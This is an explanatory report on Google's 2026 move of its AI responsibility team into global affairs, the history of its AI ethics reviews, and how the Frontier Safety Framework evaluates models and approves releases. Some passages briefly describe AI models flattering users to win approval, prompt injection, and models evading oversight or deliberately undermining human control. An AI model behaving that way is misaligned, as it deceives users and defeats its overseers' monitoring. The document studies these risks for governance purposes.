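# Google's transfer of its AI risk evaluation team from Google DeepMind to global affairs (August 2026)

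## The team, the two organisations and the terms

In late August 2026 Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving its AI responsibility team, about 90 people, from Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds its Gemini AI models, to global affairs, the organisation that handles the company's lobbying and public policy. The move would take effect in early September. The team tests whether Gemini models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also studies how chatbots affect the people who use them. The news drew attention because a team that looks for dangers in Google's models would now be part of the organisation that lobbies for the company, and some of its members feared for their independence.

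Most of what is public about the team comes from the story by Woo, who had read the internal email about the change. The fullest retelling is *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, by Blueprint for Free Speech, a non-profit that campaigns for free expression. Drecksler (2026) gives a shorter one in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*, a notice in an e-commerce newsletter. Both credit the Journal, so they do not independently confirm its story. In the trade press, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gives the same headcount and timing and describes the transfer as one part of a wider reorganisation.

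### What the team does

Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president for responsibility, led the team. In its CBRN work, the team assesses what a person with bad intentions could achieve with a Gemini model. In a typical test of this kind, specialists list the practical problems a novice would face in trying to grow a dangerous microbe, put them to the model, and judge whether its answers would have let the novice solve them. This is a general example, as neither Blueprint for Free Speech nor Drecksler names a specific test that the team ran.

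The other half of the remit is psychological, and research on flattery illustrates the kind of question involved. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who joined DeepMind in 2017, has argued that if training rewards a model for winning users' approval, the model will tend to flatter them, because flattery is the most efficient way to get approval. He calls this "social reward hacking". According to Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a Chinese digest of a profile of Gabriel, the idea influenced how Google trained Gemini. Huxiu does not place Gabriel in King's team, so his work can't be counted as the team's output.

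How much of Gemini's safety testing the team does is less clear than the headlines suggest. Blueprint for Free Speech lists CBRN testing among the team's responsibilities. Drecksler writes that the team runs the CBRN testing on Google's models, which would make it the main or only group doing so. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, is vaguer, crediting research on CBRN risks and on users' mental wellbeing to experts "across Google".

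It is not publicly known which team tests whether Google's models could help with cyberattacks or manipulate users systematically enough to cause severe harm. Both subjects fall under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the published rules that set thresholds called critical capability levels. In describing the work on Gemini 3, Google credits internal safety and security teams without naming them. The people who study chatbots' psychological effects may also run the manipulation tests, but this is a guess. DIGITIMES mentions a worry inside Google that the transfer could make the team less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models, which suggests that the team has some role in cyber testing but doesn't show how large.

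### What Google DeepMind and global affairs are for

Google created Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging DeepMind with the Brain team from Google Research. The laboratory's leadership changed three weeks before the news of the transfer. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff in the memos of 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run the laboratory and report to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Demis Hassabis, who had led the laboratory, became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

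The same memos suggest what the laboratory gets credit for. Pichai cited the Gemini app's 950 million or more monthly users and developers' demand for the models, and wrote that the company had to accelerate the work. His message does not mention safety testing, though Hassabis did write that it was critical to get the next steps towards more general AI right. A week later, the Reuters article *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reported that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had urged the laboratory at an April town hall to move faster. By August Google had delayed its new flagship Gemini model by two months because internal tests showed it trailing rivals. So Google will hold a model back, but in this case it did so over performance. An evaluator who wanted more weeks for a safety question would have been asking people who were already behind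 schedule.

The best available evidence indicates that Kent Walker was head of global affairs in August 2026. Google's *Featured authors*, an undated company list, names him as President of Global Affairs. It also gives Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu the titles they received on 5 August, so Walker held the post at some point after that reshuffle, though not necessarily in the week of the transfer.

"Lobbying and public policy" describes global affairs fairly but incompletely. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's speaker biography, *Kent Walker*, lists his responsibilities as content policy, government and regulatory affairs, and legal, risk and compliance matters. It also credits him with leading Google's advocacy on competition, content, copyright and privacy. Google's own profile page, *Kent Walker*, emphasises his oversight of the company's dealings with governments around the world.

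This organisation's remit suggests that its lobbyists do well when lawmakers trust Google and write rules it can accept, and its compliance lawyers when they find a problem before a regulator does. A worrying test result is awkward for the lobbyists but useful to the lawyers, at least if they learn of it early. Walker is responsible for both groups.

Google DeepMind also did policy work before the transfer. Tom Lue was its vice-president of Frontier AI Global Affairs and oversaw its legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*, an undated profile. The laboratory also had its own head of policy and public affairs, according to Lawfare's *Owen Larter*. Some safety and governance staff therefore already shared a boss with policy staff, which weakens any claim that the transfer mixed the two for the first time. However, Lue's teams were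 still inside the laboratory that builds the models, and the Stanford profile does not show whether King's team reported to him.

### The groups that share the work

Google has several groups with "safety" or "responsibility" in their names, so readers can easily mistake news about one for news about all of them. The main groups are described below as they were when the transfer was first reported.

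| Group | Main work | Place in Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI responsibility team | CBRN tests, studies of chatbots' effects on users | Google DeepMind, about to join global affairs |
| AGI safety and alignment researchers | Keeping very capable systems to the goals their developers intend | Google DeepMind |
| Security staff | Defending models, products and user data against attackers | Google DeepMind and other parts of Google |
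| Trust and Safety | Responsibility and safety work across Google's products, including AI testing | A central Google team |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Alignment researchers worry about a model that pursues aims nobody gave it, while a CBRN tester can worry about a model that works as designed but is used by someone who wants a weapon. The two subjects overlap. According to Google's summary, an April 2025 paper by its researchers on the path to AGI covers both deliberate misuse and systems that deceive their users. But neither account of the Journal's story lists the alignment researchers among the people who moved, and Drecksler mentions unnamed research groups that stayed in the laboratory, so "Google moved its AI safety team" is too broad a summary.

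Security staff deal with attacks on the system itself, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page so that an AI agent reading the page will follow them. Whether the model can provide dangerous information about virology is a separate problem. The two kinds of work overlap in testing whether Gemini could help a user break into someone else's computers, because the test requires security expertise and its result is a finding about dangerous capabilities.

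Trust and Safety, under vice-president Laurie Richardson, is the group most likely to cause confusion, because Google has used the word "responsibility" for its people too. Google's *Building for our AI future* explains that in April 2024 the company moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division into Google DeepMind, having recently moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety. Google DeepMind and Trust and Safety therefore both had staff who tested AI.

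Richardson also signed the foreword to the February 2026 report, which describes two specialist testing groups but not their place in the organisation. The Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering areas including child safety and harmful content. The Novel AI Testing team evaluates new kinds of system, such as agents that act on a user's behalf. The description does not link either group to the 90 people who moved.

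Committees sit above the working groups. The one closest to King's team is the Responsibility and Safety Council, a long-standing internal review body at Google DeepMind. King co-chaired it with Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page. The council reviews research, projects and outside collaborations against the AI Principles, Google's published commitments on how it will develop AI, and advises the research and product teams concerned. It works with a separate AGI Safety Council, which is led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and deals with extreme risks from future systems. The page predates the transfer, so it does not show whether King remained co-chair after her team left the laboratory.

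The Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, not the body that reviews and advises, decides whether to release a model. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, makes recommendations on long-term questions. According to GASA, Walker oversaw the creation of the AI Principles in 2018 and later became chair of a company-wide AI Responsibility Council. This is a different council from the similarly named one that King co-chaired.

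### Evaluations, uplift and red-teaming

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. The ordinary benchmarks that companies publish at a launch measure how useful a model is, but the same skill can raise both scores. For example, a model that is better at explaining failed experiments is more useful both to students and to people trying to make poisons. A dangerous-capability evaluation also has to separate what a model can do from what it is willing to do, because a model that refuses every question about pathogens will score zero even if it knows the answers, and a clever user may later find a way around the refusal.

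Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. If 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine, and 25 of a similar 100 complete it with a search engine and the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The figure depends heavily on which tools the first group has. If that group also had a rival company's chatbot, the gap might shrink to almost nothing, even though the model would be the same. A quiz given only to the model cannot measure uplift directly. It can show that the model has relevant knowledge, but somebody then has to judge how much that knowledge would help a person who lacks it.

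In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. Google describes it as unstructured testing meant to find risks that standard evaluations might miss. For the version of Gemini that operates the Chrome browser, security researchers write initial attacks and language models generate many variations on them. Evaluations with fixed questions produce scores that testers can compare across models, whereas red-teaming produces examples of failure. The number of failures found depends on the testers' skill and time, so finding none in a hurried exercise is weak evidence that a model is safe.

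### Independence, access and authority

People debating where to place evaluators tend to conflate three things evaluators need. Independence means being free to reach and report a finding without pressure from those whose interests it would harm. Access means being able to see and test unreleased models and talk to the people building them. Authority is the power to delay or stop a release, or to force a decision by someone who can. For example, a university group that may publish whatever it likes but gets the model on the same day as the public has independence but no access or authority.

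A reorganisation can change a team's independence, access and authority separately, and even in opposite directions. Leaving Google DeepMind moves King's team away from the executive whose release schedule a bad finding would upset, which could help its independence. However, the same finding could complicate its new executive's dealings with governments. The team's distance from Gemini's developers could affect its access. It may have had less authority to lose, since the Launch Review forum made the release decision. Google's description of the forum does not list its members, so it is unclear whether King's team had a vote there before September.

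## Where Google placed its AI ethics and safety reviewers, 2018 to April 2024

Two groups did most of the AI ethics work at Google that made news between 2018 and 2024. The Responsible Innovation team reviewed products, research and business deals against the AI Principles. The Ethical AI team worked in Google's research division and published papers on the harms AI systems can cause. The teams had different bosses and powers, and Google had reorganised both by April 2024, when it moved the research division's Responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind.

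### The AI Principles and the review process

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI helped analyse drone footage. The principles set seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing systems for safety, and listed four kinds of application that Google promised not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Jen Gennai helped write the principles and, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, founded the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to put them into practice. The team started with about half a dozen full-time employees.

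It is unclear who the team first reported to. Kent Walker, as head of global affairs, announced the review process in December 2018, according to VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews*. An undated conference biography, Machine Learning Week's *Jen Gennai*, gives Gennai's title as "Head of Responsible Innovation, Global Affairs". The team may therefore have been part of Walker's organisation from the beginning, but the biography could also date from after 2022, when there is better evidence that the team was there.

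Google's review process had three levels. The Responsible Innovation team handled daily operations and made the initial assessments, senior experts from across Alphabet advised on the technology, and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases and those that affected several products. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* called this council the Advanced Technology Review Council. By then, Google had also added review committees for particular businesses, such as cloud computing and health.

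A review began when a team asked for advice or when reviewers picked up a new paper or product idea. According to Google's *AI Principles review process*, the reviewers identified the relevant principles, weighed the possible benefits and harms, and consulted specialists in subjects such as privacy and security. They also relied on precedent, so a decision on facial recognition could guide later ones.

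Two decisions about synthetic speech illustrate the method. In 2019 reviewers considered a research paper on a system that could learn to imitate a new speaker from much less data than before. Google's *Responsible AI* explains that they cleared it because the system needed better recordings than an impostor could take from the internet, and because listeners could still tell the copy from the real voice. Google reported that in 2020 reviewers approved the use of text-to-speech technology in its products, provided that users consented and the devices had privacy and security protections. They refused to let Google open-source the models, because anyone could then have used them to make deepfakes.

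Google wrote in December 2018 that most of its first 100 or more reviews had found the project consistent with its AI Principles. In a small number of cases the company held back, most notably on a general-purpose facial recognition service that other firms could have built into their own software.

Google gave up potential business in some later refusals. In October 2020, a Google Cloud committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against helping a financial firm decide whom to lend to, according to a Reuters report in Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). Google Cloud had expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. The committee feared that a system trained on past lending would repeat past discrimination, and it stopped all deals on creditworthiness until researchers could solve the problem. The executive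 council had also held back new services for reading people's emotions, partly because facial expressions mean different things in different cultures.

The Responsible Innovation team shared these decisions with others. A Cloud committee turned down the lending project, and senior executives made the company-wide ruling on emotions. The team could investigate and recommend, and its advice was often influential, but people who also ran Google's businesses decided the most difficult cases.

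Google also planned an outside check, and in 2018 it promised an advisory group of external experts. It set up the group in spring 2019 and dissolved it that April after protests over its membership. Bryson (2019), an AI researcher and member of the group, wrote about the value of people who say exactly what they think and still change their minds when they learn something new. In 2020 Google started a quarterly roundtable with academics and leaders of community non-profits. Google says the roundtable helped shape its decision-making frameworks, but does not describe it as having a role in approving or rejecting products.

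### The Ethical AI team and the departures of Gebru and Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team, which had 12 people in late 2020. Samy Bengio, a research manager, oversaw their work under Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. The team's influence came from publishing, so it clashed with the company over papers rather than product launches.

Google required extra review for research on sensitive topics. In December 2020, Dave and Dastin of Reuters described correspondence in which a researcher told reviewers that every reference to Google products had been removed from one paper. An earlier draft had mentioned YouTube. Four staff researchers, including Mitchell, said they believed Google was starting to interfere with studies of technology's harms. Google said its scientists had substantial freedom.

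Gebru left that month after a dispute over a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models, the type of system behind today's chatbots. Managers wanted her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions for staying and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. Google said it accepted this as her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her for questioning the managers' order.

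Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential files out of the company. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation republished by Insurance Journal, attributes her exit and Gebru's to a dispute over fairness in Google's AI research. DeepLearning.AI's *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* also treats both exits as dismissals, although Google rejects that description of Gebru's.

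Google responded by centralising its responsible AI teams under Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described the change as an attempt to stabilise the teams. Croak reported to Dean, so the researchers remained under the executive who had publicly defended Google's handling of Gebru's paper. Google said a single organisation would coordinate the work better. It also revised its review process for research papers and appointed human resources specialists to examine certain sensitive departures.

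The new division was called Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. Its head of product said it had begun as five or six teams, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), whereas Google wrote of consolidating "dozens of research and technical teams", possibly because the two counted differently. In May 2021 Croak promised to double Google's AI ethics research staff, and later that year Google said the division was growing to 200 experts. A year after the promise, Tech Brew found that Google had given few details about its progress.

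Staff remained unsettled after the reorganisation. Bengio, whom the Ethical AI team had come to see as an ally, resigned in April 2021, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. One former employee told Bloomberg that managers discouraged work on fairness because it got in the way of "real work", and that the disagreement affected a performance review. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former workers and saw internal documents. The workers' accounts are good evidence of low morale among those interviewed, but not of how common it was among several hundred people.

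### Responsible Innovation joins the compliance office

In 2022 Google expanded the Responsible Innovation team and moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, a company-wide unit. According to BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*, that office was part of global affairs. In its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), Google said the reason was "more centralized governance across all Google product areas" and presented the change as a sign that its system had matured.

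Some members reportedly feared that moving to the compliance office would skew their work, perhaps because such an office mainly tries to keep a company within the law, while an ethics reviewer may object to a legal product. That year the team adopted a new risk assessment method that drew on the compliance office's practices and took account of expected American and European regulation, but still covered harms to society as well as legal breaches. Reviewers using it also had to consider the harm of not launching a product, such as patients going without a diagnostic tool.

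The team carried out hundreds of reviews in 2022, covering language models, datasets and products including Search, YouTube, Ads and the Assistant. Reviewers could approve a project, approve it with recommendations or ask for a more thorough redesign. A group within the team ran fairness consultations, and most projects it reviewed could launch once their developers had followed its suggestions.

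Imagen, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures, was the clearest case of Google stopping a release. Reviewers saw that realistic images of people could be used for deepfakes, pornography and other harmful content, so Google at first blocked images of people even in internal tests. Staff complained that rival models allowed them. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that existing software was good at detecting the photorealistic ones, and they relaxed the rule to allow images of people without photorealistic faces. The model also tended to produce people with lighter skin, and its pictures of different professions followed Western gender stereotypes. Google decided not to release Imagen to the public without further safeguards. It did not say whether it decided this before or after the team's move, so it is unclear from this case whether the compliance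 office changed the reviewers' judgement.

Google was also slow with LaMDA, its conversational language model. In 2021 the executive council ruled that research on large language models could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch any without a full AI Principles review. By the end of 2022 LaMDA had gone through 11 reviews, and Google was letting outsiders try it in a limited online test.

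### The launch of Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by December Google's leaders had declared a "code red". That month, according to Insurance Journal, Gennai told her team that they might have to accept compromises to release products faster. Google scored products on their readiness for release. Child safety still required a score of 100%, but on fairness, she suggested, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something".

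In March 2023 members of the team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard, Google's new chatbot, was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled them. The New York Times also reported that two reviewers had tried to stop the launch (reproduced in apicciano, *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*). Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards and called it an experiment.

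Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google had described the Advanced Technology Review Council in almost the same terms, so the group may have been the council, though Gennai did not name it. In either version, reviewers advised against the launch and Google went ahead. The council's 2021 rule required a review before launch but did not require the review to be favourable.

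Bard's case also suggests that a team's influence does not depend only on its place in the company. The reviewers were already in a compliance office, outside the groups that built Bard, but this did not give them the authority to delay it. They may still have affected how it behaved. According to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), the company limited Bard's use of personal pronouns and its claims to be human after tests in which people could have mistaken it for a human.

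Accounts differ on how many projects the team reviewed. Two employees told Bloomberg in April 2023 that ethics reviews of products and features were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, Google Cloud's deals and products, and research on sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. At the end of 2023, Google wrote that it reviewed all generative AI projects. The rules may have tightened in between, but Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, published in early 2024, still describes consultation as optional for most teams.

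The number of reviews more than doubled in 2023, to over 500, and most were about adding generative AI to products. A team of roughly 30 handled about ten a week, with help from other groups. Google was also considering a wider range of risks. It began research into whether large models could help carry out cyberattacks, joined a British biosecurity council, and worked with the polling company Gallup on how people respond to chatbots that seem human. These subjects are closer to the AI responsibility team's later remit than were the fairness questions that had dominated the early reviews.

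### The split of January 2024

WIRED's "Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog" reported in January 2024 that Google was dividing its Responsible Innovation team, which employees called RESIN. BTW Media published a shorter account under the same headline, and Digital Watch gives the same proportions for the split. These similarities suggest that all three accounts come from the same reporting.

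Gennai had left suddenly. Sara Tangdall, the team's lead AI ethics specialist, had also left, to join the software company Salesforce. Google kept about 10% of the team, roughly three people, in place and moved the rest to Trust and Safety, which mainly fought abuse of Google's services. No layoffs were reported. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesman, said that moving the work into an established operation would strengthen responsible innovation and extend it across the company. He would not say how Google would divide the reviews, which left employees unsure who would do them.

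It is also unclear whether the reviewers left global affairs. BTW Media places their old office in global affairs, and Digital Watch places Trust and Safety there too. If both are right, most of the team changed departments but stayed under Walker. Google has called Trust and Safety a "central" team without saying whom it reported to at the time.

The reviews continued in some form. Google later advertised for an *AI Principles Review Specialist, Trust and Safety*, asking for at least four years' experience in fields such as ethics, technology or policy. The advertisement does not show how many projects the reviewers assessed or whether product teams followed their advice.

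For the reviewers, the move probably changed mainly their daily surroundings. Trust and Safety had staff and tools for finding abuse across Search, Maps, Gmail and other products, which could help a small team handling 500 reviews a year. But the team was known for asking whether Google should build something at all, and it was joining a much larger operation that mostly dealt with misuse of existing products. The team also lost its founder, who had taken its cases to senior executives.

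### Responsible AI joins Google DeepMind

The second half of the rearrangement came in April 2024, when Sundar Pichai wrote that the Responsible AI teams were moving to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The teams most likely came from the division that Google had assembled under Croak, although Pichai did not name it. He also mentioned recent transfers to Trust and Safety, which are consistent with the January split.

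Pichai expected the changes to clarify responsibility at each stage of development and improve the flow of information between people working on models, products and users. In the same note, Google promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more red-teaming.

Pichai also said the whole package, which brought Google's model-building teams together in Google DeepMind, would simplify decisions and help the company work faster. He did not discuss whether people who worked beside the developers might find it harder to tell them to slow down. A little over two years later, the 2026 transfer that DIGITIMES reported took the AI responsibility team in the opposite direction, from Google DeepMind to global affairs.

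Some of the researchers who joined Google DeepMind in 2024 may have been among the 90 people who left it in 2026, but there is no public evidence of this. Pichai did not name individuals or give team sizes, and published accounts of the 2026 transfer do not give the members' earlier jobs. Google DeepMind also had its own responsibility staff, so the 2026 team need not have come from Google Research. Overlap with the old Responsible Innovation team is less likely because most of its members had moved to Trust and Safety, although some could have changed jobs afterwards.

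## The Frontier Safety Framework and who decides under it, May 2024 to April 2026

Google required a review before it launched Bard, but the review did not have to be favourable. The Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind first published in May 2024, is stricter about a small class of extreme risks. It sets out which capabilities Google considers dangerous and what has to happen before Google releases a model that has them. Other harms, such as unfair bias, still fall under the AI Principles.

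Google has issued four versions of the Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was still the latest on 23 September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*), so it was in force when the AI responsibility team changed organisations.

### Critical and tracked capability levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on critical capability levels. To define one, Google works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. Version 3.1 has five critical capability levels, plus two tracked capability levels for less severe harm.

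| Level | What a model at this level can do | Recommended security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN uplift 1 (critical) | Give people with low to medium resources enough uplift, in Google's scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| CBRN uplift (tracked) | Give the same people enough uplift to create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm | None stated |
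| Cyber uplift 1 (critical) | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (critical, exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Machine-learning research: acceleration 1 (critical) | Speed up AI development so much, in actual use, that progress is substantially faster than historical rates | Level 3 |
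| Machine-learning research: automation 1 (critical) | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost | Level 4 |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | None stated |

The security levels come from a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, developed for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards and run the model privately. Google added level 2+, which supplements RAND's level 2 with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to protect against insiders and well-funded non-state groups.

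Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. This standard is demanding because Gemini can reach the CBRN level even if a rival's chatbot already offers the same help. But Google gives no figure for "severe", so a reader can't tell whether an attack that killed 20 people would be severe or only significant. That distinction is the main difference between the critical and tracked CBRN levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, makes the same criticism.

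For the two research levels, Google can use evidence from its own work as well as tests. It reasons that criminals may try harder than its testers to get dangerous help out of a model, so tests of misuse have to be cautious. But it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own researchers should notice if a model is dramatically speeding up that research.

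Tracked capability levels are the main addition in version 3.1. Each describes a capability that is itself dangerous, and a model that reaches one needs safeguards in proportion to the risk. They differ from the alert thresholds Google already used, which indicate that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next assessment. The GovAI post supports adding tracked levels because earlier versions tied most safeguards to severe harm.

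The stealth and situational awareness level concerns what a model might do of its own accord. Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use details of its surroundings, such as which of its actions someone is monitoring. Once a model reaches this level, Google has to reassess the risk periodically, including the risk from using it inside the company. If the risk is unacceptable, Google has to add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. A model can also pass if Google judges it very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations.

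Google had used almost the same definition in versions 2.0 and 3.0 for a critical capability level called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. It has therefore moved the capability to a lower tier, but has added criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.0 had no such criteria for the level, which was "illustrative only". Google also dropped a second, higher level for models that could undermine human control even while people monitored their reasoning.

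### From a test result to a decision

The process has five steps. An invented model, Larch, shows how they fit together, and all of its scores are invented too.

Google first identifies the risks by choosing which domains to test and writing scenarios for each. One scenario for Larch might involve a person with some biology training and a small budget who wants to produce a known pathogen. If the scenario's writers assume that finding instructions is the hard part, the testers may never check whether Larch can explain why an experiment keeps failing.

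The second step is to assess the inherent risk, which is the risk without safeguards. Google does this before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Testers run what Google calls early warning evaluations, its main dangerous-capability evaluations. They give the model suitable tools and computing time, because a determined user would do the same. Suppose that the alert threshold for CBRN is 70 correct answers to 100 laboratory troubleshooting problems, and Larch gets 74. (Google can also base a threshold partly on expert judgement.)

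This result doesn't mean Larch has reached the critical capability level. Google now has to examine how close Larch is to that level, with internal and external experts "as needed", and draw up a response plan. If Larch is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include a new alert threshold. That is sensible if the test was too easy, but it also lets Google change the threshold after a model has crossed it, and version 3.1 does not name anyone who must agree to the change.

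Suppose instead the experts conclude that Larch has reached CBRN uplift level 1. Google then takes the third step, applying safeguards. It protects the weights at security level 2+ or decides that its existing protection is adequate, for instance because that protection matches what other companies do for similar models. It also trains Larch to refuse dangerous requests, monitors how people use it, and perhaps pays outsiders to report ways around the safeguards.

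In the fourth step, Google judges the residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards. Red-teamers attack the protected model, and perhaps 3 of their 1,000 attempts produce useful help for an attacker. Google has not published how many successes would be too many. Its assessors also consider how widely Google would release Larch and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. Because Larch has reached a critical capability level, Google needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is now acceptable. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

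Google can take rival models into account when deciding whether to release Larch. If another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, releasing Larch may add little risk, since an attacker could use the other model. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Allowing this comparison also partly undoes Google's strict definition of uplift, under which Google judges whether Larch is dangerous by comparing it with a world without generative AI.

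In the fifth step, an "appropriate governance function" decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. If it is, Google can release Larch, but must send any material change to the safety case back for review. If it isn't, Google can't release the model under its own rules. Staff could then strengthen the safeguards or propose a smaller launch, although Google does not set out a procedure for this.

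A refusal might not stop work on Larch. Google requires deployment safeguards against misuse only for releases outside the company, so its employees could keep using and developing the model as long as the weights were secure. Google could also give Larch to a few trusted testers without a full assessment if the governance function accepted the risk.

Google repeats the full assessment for a later version of a model such as Larch only if that version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, a model card from July 2026, refers back to the company's frontier safety evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model in the same series.

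### What changed between versions

Google's early promises about pausing were stronger than its later ones. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and autonomy (a model's ability to acquire resources and run copies of itself). Google aimed to test models after every three months of fine-tuning and at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with model size, data and better algorithms. If a model reached an alert threshold before the right safeguards were ready, Google would pause further deployment or development, or take other measures such as more precise tests.

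In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) replaced these intervals with an intention to test "regularly", and now said that a response plan "may involve" a pause. This version widened the biosecurity domain to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, dropped autonomy as a separate domain and added deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. It also made approval more formal. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says that the laboratory would make a model at a critical capability level generally available only if a governance body approved the safety case.

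In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks it covered and omitted the passage about pausing. It also extended the safety case review from general availability to all external deployments. For the machine-learning research levels, the review now covered large-scale use inside Google too. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that this was because such use can also be dangerous.

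Some definitions became less specific. In version 2.0, the CBRN level referred to a "mass casualty event", and Google gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration. By version 3.0, these had become harm "at severe scale" and progress faster than "historical rates". The newer wording lets Google use its judgement where a fixed number would work badly, but makes it harder for outsiders to show that a model has reached a given level.

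Google has weakened its language on halting development but now requires approval for more kinds of release. A bad evaluation result therefore probably has the most influence shortly before a launch, when a delay is also most expensive.

### Who approves a release

Version 2.0 was the most specific about who decides. It required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. Its examples were Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. It introduced them with "such as" and joined them with "and/or", so Google DeepMind could use any one of them or another body.

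Two of the three councils were inside the laboratory, and King co-chaired one of them, the Responsibility and Safety Council, according to Google DeepMind. King therefore headed the AI responsibility team while co-chairing a council that could approve Google's response to a worrying test. This could have given evaluators a direct route to a decision, but it also meant less separation between testing and approval. The AGI Safety Council's power to decide is less clear, because Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in April 2025 that the council made recommendations on safety measures. Version 2.0 does not list the members of any of the three councils.

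Version 3.0 removed the names and the requirement for a governance body to approve the response plan. Version 3.1 added a one-paragraph section called "Governance and Accountability". In it, Google DeepMind writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, but does not name a committee or an official. The paper *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that readers still don't know who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

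The "appropriate governance function" is most likely the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind. Google wrote in February 2026 that this forum approves model releases, but neither document connects the two, so this is an inference. If it is correct, the final decision belonged to a forum in the laboratory that builds the models, at least until the transfer.

Version 3.1 does not specify who evaluators report to, and it gives them no power to stop a release and no stated right to take a disagreement to Alphabet's board or publish their findings. An evaluator could presumably use the escalation procedures, but Google does not explain who would hear the complaint or whether it would delay the launch in the meantime. The framework gives authority to the governance function, while the evaluators' independence and access depend on internal arrangements that Google has not published.

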